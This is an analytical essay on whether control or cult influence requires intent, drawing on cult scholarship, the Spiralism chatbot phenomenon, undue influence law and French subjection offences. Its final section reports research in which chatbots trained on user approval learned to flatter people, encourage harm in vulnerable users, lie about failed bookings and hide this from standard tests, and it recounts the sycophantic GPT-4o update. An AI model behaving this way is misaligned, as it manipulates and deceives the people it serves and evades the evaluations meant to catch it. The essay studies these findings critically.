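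Suppose Ana, who has lost touch with her friends, joins five people who meet on Thursdays to treat their insomnia with breathing exercises. The exercises don't help much, but the company does. After some months, one of them suggests that people who can't sleep notice something that sleepers miss, and the others like the idea. They start meeting every night because they are awake anyway. Ana's sister thinks the idea is nonsense, and the group decides, quite kindly, that a sleeper wouldn't understand. A year later, Ana sees nobody outside the group. She is afraid to leave because she would lose her only friends and the one explanation of her life that she likes.

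None of the six planned this, and the other five are as stuck as Ana. They acted on purpose, but their aim was to comfort each other. West and Langone's definition excludes them because nobody is pursuing a leader's goals. Zablocki would also have trouble finding a goal, though Ana's reasons for staying are the ones he describes. It seems natural to say that the group has a hold on her, and less natural to say that anyone in it controls her. This is some evidence that "control" ordinarily suggests a controller, but it does not show that Ana is any freer than someone with a guru.

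Real groups are harder to classify than this one. Dawson, in *Cults and New Religious Movements*, reports Bainbridge and Stark's view that any actual movement probably mixes elements of all three models. A founder may start with a vision, discover that it makes money, and end up unable to tell whether the vision or the money motivates him. If cult influence required him to intend to manipulate, the same meeting might count as cult influence one year and not the next, even if nothing changed for the people who attended.

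### The charge that "cult" means a group one dislikes

Many scholars of new religions think these concepts already cover too much. Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony argued in 1982 that talk of brainwashing turns an unpopular faith into a medical problem. This mattered at the time because some American families were hiring "deprogrammers" to seize adult converts and hold them until they gave up their new religion. In 1993 James Richardson proposed that scholars stop using the word "cult" because the public had come to hear it as an accusation. Massimo Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religion, regards brainwashing as a myth that people turn to when they can't believe anyone would freely choose a faith they find absurd.

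*Field Studies and Religious Movements* criticizes the popular press for tending to call any group outside the largest denominations a cult, and researchers for adding to the confusion with conflicting definitions. According to Psychiatric Times, this vagueness has fuelled the dispute about why people join, in which most sociologists prefer a "deliberative" account. On that account, people join because of what they think of the group, as they might join a political party.

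Psychologists have had the same argument. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report on deceptive and indirect persuasion by a task force that Singer led and that included West and Langone. The association's board found that the report lacked scientific rigour, but added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Critics of the brainwashing idea have often quoted only the board's criticism of the report.

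The objection is strong because the lists of features fit many respectable institutions. In a strict convent, a novice gives up her name, sees little of her family, confesses regularly and is taught to distrust her own judgement. The army takes away recruits' clothes, cuts off their hair and deprives them of sleep. Schein saw the resemblance himself and compared what he had found in China with practices in American prisons, hospitals and religious orders. A critic could also say that Lifton took a movement he detested, McCarthyism, and found that it matched his list.

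Defenders reply that their criteria concern how a group treats its members, not what it believes. Lifton says that each of the world's major religions has at some time shown both totalist and more open tendencies, so each religious setting has to be judged on its own characteristics. West and Langone limited their definition to one type of cult. Zablocki thought that opponents had rejected the whole concept of brainwashing because some people misused it, which is a poor reason to reject a concept. These are good replies to the charge that the criteria must pick out unpopular beliefs, but they are weaker as a defense of how people apply the criteria, because outsiders usually look for coercion only in groups they already find odd.

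An effects-based definition would include some cases that a requirement of intention excludes, but the convent isn't one of them. The woman in charge of the novices intends to change who they are, and she restricts their letters home to do it. She differs from a cult leader because the novice knew the rules before she arrived, has years to change her mind before her final vows, and can go home. These are facts about information and exit, and anyone can check them without knowing the older woman's intentions.

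Requiring intent also invites abuse, because people who dislike a group easily believe that its leader is a fraud, and he has no simple way to prove otherwise. Courts face the same problem when they are asked to undo gifts to religious groups. A definition that does not depend on the leader's motives gives critics less reason to invent them.

An effects-based definition mainly adds groups like Ana's, and there may be a great many of them. Tight circles of friends, fan communities and start-ups all absorb people, and most who give up their evenings to one are glad they did. So a definition that drops intention needs a demanding test of effect. The group must have caused a member to lose much of her ability to leave or to hear from anyone who disagrees, not just given her new friends and odd opinions.

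Even a demanding test leaves open which members to examine. The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979, and reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that roughly nine in ten did not join. The workshops therefore did almost nothing to the average visitor, but that average does not show how the church affected someone who joined and stayed for ten years.

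### Spiralism

The chatbot mysticism known as Spiralism is a good test case because it looks like a religion but has nobody in charge. Adele Lopez gave it the name after reading through hundreds of Reddit accounts in search of "awakened" chatbots. In the typical case described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a user introduced a chatbot in the spring of 2025 that now had a name and talked about spirals, flames and "recursion". The user and chatbot formed what they called a dyad, and the user began posting the chatbot's manifestos. In some cases, the chatbot eventually wrote every comment on the account.

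Many of these pairs also tried to spread the experience. They posted "seeds", which are prompts that bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which hold enough information to restore a particular character after the conversation ends or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT and found that about half worked. She considers such projects a very consistent development, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports them in about 30 percent of cases, so most users may never have tried to recruit anyone. In the discussion under her post, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

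Journalists quickly compared this to a cult. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes a "cult-like community" whose members meet on Reddit and Discord, a chat platform. According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, Lopez rejected the label in Rolling Stone because the chatbots do not coordinate and the people are organising themselves. Specialists mentioned in SPZH's *New “religion” centered on faith in AI emerging in the world* also see no leader, hierarchy or physical dependency, but they do see a resemblance to a cult in the strong emotional bonds and the sense of having been chosen.

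Lopez isn't sure that Spiralism even has a shared doctrine. The chatbots keep returning to the same themes, but those that reject Spiralism seem to do so because their users reject it. This also makes the movement a poor fit for Bainbridge and Stark's third model, in which people develop odd ideas together by talking to each other, as Ana's group did. Lopez reports that some users were upset to find strangers posting the insights they thought they had reached with their own chatbot. If they got these insights from the same product and not from each other, early Spiralism was more like many people separately reading the same book than like a congregation.

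Spiralism also does not fit the usual scale of organisation. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society summarises a later scheme by Stark and Bainbridge, whose loosest category is the "audience cult". Audience cults have almost no formal organisation because their followers are not seriously committed. Spiralism has very little organisation, yet some of its followers gave up most of their other interests online. They seem committed to the chatbot, which is available at all hours and can keep someone occupied without any organisation.

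Most of Lifton's features are missing among Spiralists. They have a private vocabulary and a claim to deep truth, but Lopez does not describe forced confessions or a campaign against the impure, and anyone on Reddit can tell them they are wrong. Leaving was often easy. Some users changed their minds when the chatbot produced a falsehood too blatant to overlook, and many returned to their former interests after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025. Others grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. For these people the cost of leaving, in Zablocki's sense, was high, although no group imposed it.

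Lopez prefers to compare the chatbot characters to parasites. She points out that biological parasites do not usually intend anything, and says a character would count as a parasite if it harmed its user and got the user to spread it. She distinguishes characters that behave this way by accident from those that pursue it as agents, and thinks the first explanation is mostly right. She also notes that the user often wants to awaken something and is eager to show it off. In such cases, there may be no one else who intends to influence the user.

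A commenter on her post objected that this sounded more like misguided altruism, since people who believe a conscious being needs their help have a reason to post on its behalf. The commenter argued that calling them "hosts" is like describing Christianity as a strange text that gets people to copy it, without mentioning what Christians believe. Scholars of new religions make the same objection to the word "brainwashing", and it is just as strong here, because both words let an outsider ignore the convert's reasons.

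Lopez answered that an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, and the fungus would still be a parasite. That is true, but we know that the fungus harms the ant, while the harm to users is in dispute. Lopez says that most of the characters reinforce false beliefs, and that she could not honestly write that most cases were harmless. She chose not to discuss individual users' delusions, partly to protect them from hostile attention. That was considerate, but it leaves readers unable to judge how often the relationships did more harm than a strange hobby would. The evidence perhaps supports calling a few of these relationships controlling in their effects, but it does not support calling Spiralism a cult.

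People may be less guarded against influence when nobody intends to manipulate them. A commenter on *Folie à Machine*, another LessWrong post, observes that it concerns something that, unlike a cult leader or a scammer, "has no agenda of its own", and is therefore unlikely to set off the user's defences. Most of us have learned to ask what a flatterer wants, but that habit doesn't help much if the flatterer wants nothing.

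### A guru in every phone

The psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026), who works on delusions associated with AI, imagines a case in which someone does have an agenda. A charismatic influencer releases a model that speaks as him. Followers scan a QR code and can then talk to their prophet alone, at any hour. The model has information about their doubts and could time each revelation for the greatest effect. It might express affection for them for hours and then, at three in the morning, tell them they are worthless unless they cut off their families.

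Pollak calls this the industrialisation of coercive control. A human leader gets tired and can work on only so many disciples. A model has no such limits, and its influence would spread through many private conversations, with no compound for the police to visit. Pollak says this is speculation, but parts of it already exist. In *Spiralware*, Pollak recounts how Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic with some 700,000 Instagram followers, announced an AI called The Architect in early 2025. It began as a free version of ChatGPT trained on his writings and is now a paid feature of a streaming service. People on his tours have gathered round a phone at Stonehenge to hear it speak. Other companies sell chatbots based on the teachings of living gurus.

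None of this shows that Grant or anyone else wants to control a follower. Pollak defines spiralware as AI that someone has "intentionally configured or ritualised" to bring about spiritual transformation, and he doesn't think all of it is harmful. Many priests and therapists also intend to transform people. This intention is the kind West and Langone describe only if the techniques are manipulative and serve the guru's goals in ways that may harm his followers.

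The table compares Ana's group and Spiralism with the worst version of Pollak's scenario, in which a guru instructs his model to separate followers from their families so that they depend on him.

| Definition | Aim it refers to | Ana's group | Spiralism | The guru's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifton's eight features | Manipulation planned from above, often by believers | A few features, but no plan | A few features, but no plan | Probably fits if other views are shut out |
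| Lifton's three marks | Exploitation by a leader | No: no leader | No: no leader | Yes, if he exploits them |
| Schein | Captors' wish to change a prisoner | No: nobody is confined | No: nobody is confined | Doubtful: followers can close the app |
| West and Langone | Leaders' goals | No | No | Yes, if his followers count as a group |
| Zablocki | Making members deployable | Doubtful: no leader and no such goal | No | Possibly, if he wants them to act for him |
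| Hassan | Mostly effect: dependence and obedience | Possibly, if she obeys the group's cause | Possibly, for the most absorbed users | Yes, if it works |
| DSM-5 | None beyond "coercive persuasion" | Depends on Ana's state and on what counts as coercion | The same, for each user | The same, for each follower |

The guru's model may not fit the older definitions of a cult, for a reason unrelated to intention. Those definitions assume a group whose members watch and reward the recruit, but Pollak's followers may never meet. If that rules out a cult, then a man could deliberately isolate ten thousand people and not be running a cult, because he had also isolated them from each other.

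Now suppose a second guru uploads thirty years of lectures to a chatbot service and leaves it to run without him. He gives no instructions about anyone's family. Ruth subscribes and complains to the chatbot about her sister. Its replies, in his voice, warmly agree with her, and over the winter they persuade her to stop seeing her sister. She listens because she takes the words to be his. The first guru's followers may have received exactly the same messages. Ruth is devoted to a leader, and his authority led her to cut off her sister, but he had no plan for her and has never heard of her.

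## When do courts undo influence that nobody meant to be improper?

Suppose Ruth is so grateful to this second guru that she sends him £40,000, nearly all her savings. Neither he nor the chatbot that speaks in his voice asked for it. A year later she loses her faith in him and wants the money back. She might not have to prove to an English court that he meant to manipulate her. She could rely on undue influence, a doctrine that lets a court set aside a gift or contract because one person's influence over another impaired free consent. The doctrine is part of equity, the rules that English judges developed to soften the results of stricter law. In its leading case, a believer also gave away almost everything she had.

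### Miss Allcard's gift

*Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) recounts how Miss Allcard came to give her inheritance to a religious order. In 1868 she was 26, and her wealthy father had just died. Her priest introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London, and she joined in 1870. As a full member she promised to live in poverty and obey the superior, Miss Skinner. She made most of her large gifts from 1871 to 1874. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued for the return of £10,171 in money and railway stock, worth very roughly £1.3 million in 2020.

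She lost at the trial. The Spectator, a weekly magazine, reported in February 1887 that she was unusually intelligent, had known exactly what she was doing, and had kept signing cheques for years to carry out her gifts. She had also taken advice from her brother, a barrister. Mr Justice Kekewich concluded that she had acted freely. He added that if he had found undue influence, he would have had to order even innocent holders to return the property.

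Miss Allcard's appeal concerned only two transfers of railway stock from 1874. The appeal judges found no fraud and no pressure beyond the vows she had chosen to take, and Miss Skinner had kept nothing for her own benefit. But the sisterhood's rules forbade Miss Allcard to seek outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent. When Miss Allcard spoke of leaving, Miss Skinner told her that she was bound to the sisterhood for life. The judges presumed that Miss Skinner's influence had produced the gifts, and Miss Skinner could not prove otherwise.

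The judges gave different reasons, and lawyers still argue about the difference. Lord Justice Cotton, quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), said that the court steps in as a matter of public policy, to stop people from abusing such relationships, and need not find that the recipient did anything wrong. Lord Justice Lindley asked whether the aim was to save people from their own folly or from "being victimised by other people", and chose the second, according to The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and Its Responsibilities*. Yet it is odd to call Miss Allcard a victim of people who had done nothing wrong. Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as "a fetter placed upon the conscience of the recipient", which means it limits what Miss Skinner may keep rather than what Miss Allcard may give.

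Miss Allcard still got nothing back, because she sued about six years after leaving the sisterhood and the court treated her delay as confirming the gift. (The Spectator had mentioned that her first Catholic director talked her out of reclaiming the money, so she may have been under his influence by then.) The delay counted against her because what she chose after the sisterhood's influence had ended was better evidence of what she wanted than what she chose under it. By the same reasoning, a court that wanted to know whether Ruth had freely given up her friends for Tom would look at what she did once she was away from him.

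### How a claimant proves it today

The modern rules come from the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals, each involving a wife who had put up her home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. Lord Nicholls, with the support of all the judges, described two kinds of undue influence. The first, called actual undue influence, is open pressure such as an unlawful threat, and the claimant has to prove what the other person did. The second arises when someone gains ascendancy over another person and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without any persuasion. Claimants in these cases often have no particular act to point to, but they can be helped by a presumption of undue influence.

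To use it, Ruth would first have to show that she placed trust and confidence in the guru. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume the influence and do not allow evidence against it. Allen notes that this applies to religious advisers and their followers, but not to husbands and wives. The guru may not count as Ruth's adviser, because he has never heard of her. She would then have to prove her trust and confidence in him, perhaps with two years of messages to his chatbot.

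She would also have to show that the gift calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls thought the law would be "rightly open to ridicule" if it treated every child's Christmas present to a parent as suspect. He kept Lindley's test, under which a gift needs explaining if it is too large to account for by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. A £40,000 gift that leaves a woman with almost nothing would probably meet that test, but a monthly subscription to the guru's chatbot would not.

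The guru would then have to produce evidence that Ruth had made up her own mind, usually by showing that she took independent advice. Even that may not be enough, because a person can fully understand a gift and still make it under someone else's influence. If the guru's evidence is inadequate, the court can infer undue influence and set the gift aside. Lord Nicholls insists that the presumption only shifts the burden of producing evidence, so a claimant who wins this way has established undue influence as a fact, just as if she had proved a threat.

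In most of the *Etridge* appeals, the wives' opponents were banks, which had not influenced anyone. A bank that accepts a guarantee in good faith can still lose it if the bank ought to have known that the husband got his wife's agreement by misconduct. This form of constructive knowledge is unusual because the bank has to take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, whatever it knows about the couple. It has to make sure that someone explains the risk to her, usually a solicitor who then confirms having done so, but it need not investigate the marriage. The House of Lords imposed this duty because such guarantees are risky as a class.

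### Recipients who had done nothing improper

In *Hammond v Osborn*, Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone, gave £297,005 to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who shopped for him and brought him meals. The gift was nearly 92 per cent of his liquid assets, and cashing in his investments made him liable for almost £50,000 in tax. He had raised the idea several times, and she had politely said nothing. When he insisted, she asked whether he was sure but never told him the total. The trial judge let her keep the money.

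The Court of Appeal took a stricter view. According to the case summary *Hammond v Osborn and Another*, Mrs Osborn could not rebut the presumption merely by showing that the gift was spontaneous and that she had not pressed Mr Pritler for it. She had to show that he made it after full, free and informed thought. She is an imperfect example of an innocent recipient because she lied to his family's solicitors about his papers after his death, though the trial judge accepted that her husband had frightened her into silence.

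In *Pesticcio v Huet* (2004), a woman whose brother had given her his house argued that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing, but her appeal failed. According to Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the court held that it could intervene without a dishonest or wrongful act, and that it would examine the circumstances and the continuing relationship rather than anything in particular she had done. The fact that the giver had a solicitor does not settle the matter either. *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, a summary of the same case under another name, explains that the solicitor's advice must actually free the giver from the influence.

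An Australian case that Allen describes goes further. In *Hartigan* (2002), a follower of Hare Krishna read scriptures about giving and decided to give her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a community. They told her the gift was too large and she had misunderstood what they meant by giving. She gave them the house anyway, and they accepted it. The court found undue influence even though it saw no exploitation or impropriety.

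These cases differ from *Allcard*, where Miss Skinner did intend to direct the sisters' lives, since they had promised to obey her. Like Tom, she meant to influence someone and saw nothing improper in doing so. The founders in *Hartigan*, by contrast, advised against what their influence led the woman to do. So the doctrine can apply even when the recipient did not want the influence to have the result it had.

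### Impaired consent or exploitation?

In a 1995 essay, the legal scholars Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued that undue influence is about the claimant's impaired consent and not about "wicked exploitation", as *Defendant Sided Unjust Factors* quotes them. Their view fits the cases of innocent recipients well. If a stranger mistypes an account number and sends you £500, you have done nothing wrong, but you generally have to give it back because he never meant you to have it. On their view, a gift from someone whose judgment was not her own is defective in much the same way.

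What a recipient has to prove also supports Birks and Chin. To keep the money, Mrs Osborn had to prove something about Mr Pritler's decision, and proving her own honesty would not have been enough. In 2022 the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries, approved Birks and Chin's analysis and said that undue influence need not be a civil wrong, according to *Undue Reticence on Undue Influence*, a note on the decision.

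Other judgments focus on the defendant's behaviour. Lord Nicholls said in *Etridge* that undue influence "has a connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused their influence. Two years later the Privy Council heard *R v Attorney General for England and Wales*. R was a soldier in the SAS, an elite British army regiment, and Iraqi forces had captured him in the 1991 Gulf War (*Who Dares Whinges*, 2003). After former comrades published books about the mission, the army told him to sign a confidentiality contract or leave the regiment. He signed, then later tried to escape the contract by claiming duress and undue influence. He lost, though Lord Scott dissented on undue influence (Neyers, *New PC Decision*, 2003). The Privy Council said that the doctrine has concentrated on "unfair exploitation" of a relationship (quoted in *Udue Influence*, 2008, a set of teaching notes). R's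 commanders had great influence over him, but they were not exploiting him by trying to keep the army's secrets.

Birks and Chin could accept that result. R understood the contract and disliked it, but he signed because he wanted to stay in the regiment. The choice was hard, but he used his own judgment. A Court of Appeal case from 2010 is harder for them to accept. A wife agreed to put up her home to pay off her husband's credit card debts while he hid an affair from her. *Hewett v First Plus Financial Group Plc* reports that the court did not require her will to have been overborne, and that Lord Justice Briggs based her right to undo the transaction on her husband's abuse of her confidence, an "equitable wrong". She could think for herself, but he owed her the truth about the affair and withheld it.

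Impaired judgment is also not enough to undo a gift; another person must have played some part in the decision. In *Allcard*, Bowen said that people under the most complete influence of religious feeling are "perfectly free to act upon it" in disposing of their property. A convert who reads the Gospels on her own and gives everything to a hospital she has never visited may be in the same state of mind as Miss Allcard, but she has no claim.

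*Defendant Sided Unjust Factors* calls the choice between consent and exploitation misleading because the doctrine is concerned with both. That view fits the cases better than either theory alone. But it is hard to find exploitation in *Pesticcio* or *Hartigan* unless the word covers accepting a very large gift from someone who depends on you without making sure she has decided for herself, which a recipient can do without any plan. Even this weaker fault is doubtful in *Hartigan*, where the founders did warn the woman, though not effectively.

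Ruth's guru would probably have to repay the £40,000 if Birks and Chin are right and his influence over her impaired her judgment. If the doctrine requires some misuse of influence, the outcome would depend largely on what he did when the money arrived. If he noticed the amount and spent it without asking who she was, a court might well find that unfair, even though he had not set out to exploit her.

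### Two French crimes

French law also treats this kind of influence as a crime, punishable by prison. A law of 12 June 2001, which Parliament passed with sects in mind, extended an existing offence of abusing a person's weakness. *Panorama des décisions rendues en matière d'abus de faiblesse* (2015), a survey of court decisions published by UNADFI, a French association that campaigns against sects, explains that the old offence protected people who were weak for reasons such as age, illness or pregnancy. The 2001 law added people in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". According to the wording quoted in Ménard's *Amendement n° 3* (2024), this state must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques capable of altering the person's judgment.

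This offence has a demanding mental element, because the abuse must be fraudulent. That means the offender must know about the person's weakness and take advantage of it to lead them into an act or omission. The act or omission must also seriously harm them, as when a follower hands over her house. A leader who made his followers obedient but then asked nothing of them would therefore be hard to convict.

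The law of 10 May 2024 closes part of this gap. It amends the earlier article and adds psychological subjection to the title of that part of the code (Journal officiel, *Loi n° 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024*, 2024). The new Article 223-15-3 separately covers placing a person in subjection, keeping them there, and fraudulently abusing that state, according to AP-HP's summary for hospital staff, *Loi n° 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024*. The effect can now be a serious deterioration in physical or mental health, so the victim need not have acted to her own disadvantage. A committee report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, describes the aim as punishing conduct that has "the effect" of creating subjection. The Senate struck out the proposal, and Paris, Gouffier Valente and colleagues (2024) moved to restore it in *Amendement n° CL89*.

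The word "fraudulent" applies to abusing someone's subjection but not to the new offence of placing or keeping them in it. The new offence still requires intention, because Article 121-3 of the French Penal Code requires it for offences this serious unless the law makes carelessness enough, which it does not do here. The offender presumably has to exert the pressure or use the techniques knowingly. It is less clear whether he must also want the victim to end up in subjection, and the courts will have to decide. The wording does not require him to want the victim's health to suffer.

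France's 2001 offence fits Tom badly, because he took nothing from Ruth and thought he was saving her. The 2024 offence fits him better if a court considers his arguments and the hidden messages serious or repeated pressure, if that pressure left Ruth in subjection, and if her health suffered badly enough.

| Ground | What the influencer must have done or meant | What must have happened to the other person | Consequence |
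|---|---|---|---|
| Actual undue influence | Applied improper pressure | She entered a transaction because of it | The court undoes the transaction |
| Presumed undue influence | Nothing, or misuse of influence, depending on the theory | She trusted him, and the transaction calls for explanation | The same, unless evidence shows that she decided freely |
| French abuse of weakness (2001) | Fraudulently exploited a known weakness | An act or omission that seriously harms her | Prison or a fine |
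| French placing or keeping in subjection (2024) | Knowingly applied pressure or techniques; the rest is unsettled | Subjection, with serious damage to health or a seriously harmful act or omission | Prison or a fine |

### Fault and what the defendant loses

The law requires less fault to undo a gift than to punish a person, for good reason. An order against Mrs Osborn takes away money that used to be Mr Pritler's, while a prison sentence takes away Tom's own liberty. If a judge makes Mrs Osborn prove that Mr Pritler thought the matter over and she can't, the main injustice to her is that she loses a present. Nobody should go to prison because he couldn't prove that his partner had taken good advice. The contrast is less sharp when a recipient has spent the money in good faith, as the sisterhood did with much of what Miss Allcard gave. Miss Skinner's lawyers made this point.

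This limits what either body of law can tell us about control. The judge in *Hartigan* was deciding whether a woman should get her house back, so the case is only weak support for the view that control needs no intention. Nor does the French word "fraudulent" establish that control does need intention, since legislators have reasons to protect defendants that have nothing to do with the meaning of control. The undue influence cases do show, more modestly, that English judges have been able to recognise one person's power over another's will for well over a century without first finding a wrongdoer. In a case without fraud, for example, Bowen described an "all-powerful religious influence" as subordinating one person's will to another's.

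Chatbot cases usually involve no gift or transaction that a court could set aside under the doctrine. Some users trust a chatbot more than they trust anyone they know, and if it were a person, a court might find the necessary trust and confidence. But a chatbot owns nothing and cannot receive a gift. Its maker usually receives only a subscription, which ordinary motives easily explain. The families in the California suits mostly describe losing a son's company, his judgment and finally his life, and refunding the subscription would restore none of these. Similarly, a court could order the guru to return Ruth's £40,000, but it could not undo the winter in which she stopped speaking to her sister.

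The French offences do not require a transaction, and damage to health is enough for the new one. But they do require an offender who applies pressure or uses a technique, and members of Parliament assumed in debate that this would be a person. The Senate's version of the bill would have raised the maximum penalty for abuse of weakness to five years in prison when someone committed it through an online service, according to the Senate's comparison of the texts. The senators saw the internet as a tool for manipulators.

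Undue influence could still matter where a chatbot's maker sells more than a subscription. A lonely man might spend his savings on virtual gifts for a companion chatbot, which thanks him warmly for each one. His spending calls for an explanation, and because the company keeps the money, a court could order it to repay him. The company would answer that he trusted the character and hardly thought about the business behind it. *Etridge* does not address whether that kind of trust is enough.

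## How can training on approval produce controlling behaviour?

A companion chatbot that thanks a lonely man warmly for every gift may do so because its maker told it to, or because it picked up the habit in training without anyone asking for it. In approval training, the model repeatedly writes replies, something scores them, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that scored well. The score can combine several measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company takes into account. The weight OpenAI gives to each shapes how the model behaves.

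The model that predicts people's ratings is called a reward model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe building one at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues collected a million replies, with and without hearts, and trained a model to predict the chance of a heart from the reply and the conversation before it. They then had a chatbot write four replies to each message and trained it on the one with the best score. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, and a penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than a version trained with no weight on hearts.

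People tend to leave hearts on encouraging replies, and the most visible change Han and colleagues noticed was a more positive and bubbly tone. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot kept closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart as they sign off.

### One reply or a whole conversation

The effect of this training depends on how far ahead the score looks. Call the conversation so far x, the chatbot's next reply y, and the predicted rating R(x, y). If developers train on single replies, they adjust the model to make the average value of this as high as possible:

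R(x, y)

If they train on whole conversations of n replies, they maximise the average value of a sum:

R(x₁, y₁) + R(x₂, y₂) + … + R(xₙ, yₙ)

In the sum, x₂ includes the user's answer to y₁, which might have been different if she had read another reply. The first reply therefore affects every later term. In the single-reply objective, x is given, and the reply's later effects on the user don't change its score.

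Suppose Ruth complains to her chatbot about her sister. If it suggests that she ring her sister and talk it over, she rates that reply 0.6 out of 1. The reply leaves her much as she was, and she rates the next nine replies 0.6 as well. If it instead tells her that her sister has never understood her, she finds this a little harsh and rates it 0.5, but she begins to rely on the chatbot and rates the next nine replies 0.8. Training on single replies favours the suggestion to ring, which she rated higher. Training on the total over ten replies favours the remark about her sister, which leads to 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7 rather than 6.0. That total is higher only because the remark made Ruth rely on the chatbot and rate its later replies more highly.

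Single-reply training can also isolate Ruth. If she likes hearing the worst about her sister, both kinds of training favour the remark. But single-reply training would favour it just as much if it had no effect on her relationship with her sister, so her isolation is a by-product. In whole-conversation training, the change in Ruth is part of what earns the reward. That is closer to what a controlling partner does, although whether it amounts to intent is a separate question.

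The rating of a single reply can also depend on what the user does afterwards. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model at Chai, a companion app, that predicted whether the user would keep writing. The system drafted four replies and sent the one with the best score, without retraining the chatbot. In the better versions of the model, a reply counted as a success only if the user sent at least two more messages. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised the share of users still returning a month later by about 30 per cent.

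Training a chatbot to keep people writing is different from training it to please them. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict top ratings rather than continued conversation, conversations grew by only about 1 per cent, within the margin of error. The two targets conflict most clearly when the user says goodbye. A warm farewell may earn a good rating, but if the user then leaves, it gets no credit from a system that scores replies by whether the user keeps writing.

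### Finding the users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when its ratings come from users instead of paid raters. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down, because repeatedly retraining a model on real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. The model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

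They trained it in four settings, in which users confided in it as a therapist, asked it to book tickets with a tool that failed, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. For example, the therapist encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and the booking assistant claimed to have made bookings that had failed.

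At first, every simulated therapy user rewarded replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, which is hard to believe of people in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided these users into a "gameable" group, who would reward such replies, and an ordinary group, who would not. The background text included hints that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even in a version where the text never called anyone gullible.

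Such a small group can matter even though the other 98 per cent punish bad advice, because a model that can tell the groups apart can raise its score with the 2 per cent without lowering its score with the rest. The group's small size may slow the learning, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

Each therapy conversation contained only one reply, so this result is about finding vulnerable people rather than making them vulnerable. The setting about trying something harmful came closer to making them vulnerable. In that setting, a user who took up smoking, for example, had a good experience and rated the next reply more highly. The model therefore got higher ratings by talking the user into it, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no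 significant increase in harm. The experiment therefore adds little evidence, beyond the arithmetic of Ruth's two replies, that training on long conversations would produce more control.

They also asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often proposed to manipulate or deceive him for his own benefit. This sounds like Tom, who hid Ruth's messages to rescue her from her friends. In rare cases the model wrote down a plainly harmful motive. Both kinds of reasoning are weak evidence of its motives, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its reply. Williams and colleagues suspect that the training taught the model to find excuses for whatever had earned a reward, but they draw no firm conclusion about what it was trying to do.

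The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the problem, and when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

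These results came from small models and simulated people, although larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family showed the same pattern. In 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta tested part of the idea on real users. As they gave more weight to hearts, the chatbot's average helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. These findings support the claim that approval can conflict with safety outside a simulation, but they don't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. The 28 per cent gain is an average over a test with at least a million messages per version, and bad treatment of one user in fifty could easily go unnoticed in such an average.

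### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the same conflict in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o on the 24th and 25th and began withdrawing it on the 28th. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the update's several changes was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT.

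OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also reported that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

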